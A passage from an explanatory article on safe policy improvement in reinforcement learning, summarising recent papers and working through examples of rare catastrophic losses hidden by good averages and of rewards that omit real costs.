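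In a follow-up paper, *Reliable Policy Iteration*, Eshwar, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) repeated the Cartpole test with only eight neurons per layer. The new method ended at 85 out of about 99, compared with 42 for the deep Q-network and 90 for PPO. The ranking stayed broadly similar when they halved or doubled gravity or the masses. They retrained the systems after each change, so this doesn't test how a trained policy performs when its environment changes.

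Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) combine cautious updates with better models in *Deep SPI*. Their algorithm keeps each update close to the current policy and trains a model to predict transitions and rewards accurately there. They prove that updates within a suitable neighbourhood improve the policy steadily. On 57 Atari games, the algorithm matched or exceeded other strong algorithms, including PPO.

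### A good average can hide a disaster

Suppose the baseline earns 10 in every episode. The candidate earns 12, except that in one episode out of 1,000 one of its actions destroys a machine and the return is −1,000. Its average is

0.999 × 12 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 10.99

The candidate policy has a higher average return than the baseline, so every per-episode mixture of the two meets the safety guarantee, even with a tolerance of zero. When each episode uses the candidate with probability α = 0.1, the average return is 10.10, but the chance of losing at least one machine over 10,000 episodes is 63%. Lowering α makes such losses rarer but no less severe. Under a per-step mixture, the risk also depends on how many candidate actions an episode contains.

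A trial could easily miss the problem. If the candidate runs for 500 episodes, there is a 61% chance that no disaster occurs, and the estimated return is then 12.

One remedy is to limit the average return of the worst 1% of episodes. For the baseline this is 10. For the mixture with α = 0.1, disasters make up a hundredth of the worst 1%, and the average there falls to

0.01 × (−1,000) + 0.99 × 10 = −0.1

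If this average must stay at 9 or above, α can be at most 0.0099, or about one episode in 100. That calculation uses the true frequency of disasters, which nobody would know in advance. If the user knows only that no episode can return less than −1,000, α must stay below one in 100,000.

A useful limit of this kind therefore needs bounds on both the size of the worst loss and its frequency. To justify α = 0.1 here, the frequency would have to be below about one in 10,000 candidate episodes. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 candidate episodes without a disaster, and this candidate would destroy about 30 machines over that many episodes. The theory would also need new proofs, because the performance difference lemma applies to expected sums of rewards, and the average of the worst episodes isn't one.

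The worst 1% of runs in the SPIBB experiments shows how much an unlucky log can harm learning, but not how often a learned policy leads to a rare bad outcome. Galesloot and colleagues learn a policy from a new log in each run and average the expected returns of the worst 1% of these policies. A policy with an expected return of 10.99 would look good by this measure even if it carried a small risk of disaster. Their shield addresses that risk more directly, but it requires a list of unsafe states, and even their strictest threshold of 1% could allow an action with a 0.1% risk.

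### The reward may measure the wrong thing

Suppose the advertiser now pays $8 for each pop-up, and the shop knows exactly how many visitors return. Always showing pop-ups appears to bring in 8/0.7 = $11.43 per visitor, so the shop concludes that it should show them. But annoyed visitors call the help desk. These calls cost the shop $2 per pop-up, and the log doesn't record that cost. After subtracting it, always showing pop-ups brings in 6/0.7 = $8.57 per visitor.

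If the shop shows pop-ups to 10% of its visitors, its recorded earnings rise by 14 cents per visitor and its true earnings fall by 14 cents. Changing α scales both numbers without changing their signs. The model error is zero, so no bound on it can reveal the mistake.

Simão and colleagues allow for errors in the reward as well as in the transitions. Their bound covers the difference between the average reward in the log and the long-run average of the same recorded reward. That difference shrinks as data accumulate, but the missing $2 does not, so a larger log would only make the shop more certain that pop-ups are profitable.

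The reward omits help-desk calls, so the shop has to measure them separately. If it assigns each visitor at random to pop-ups or banners, it can later compare calls from the two groups.
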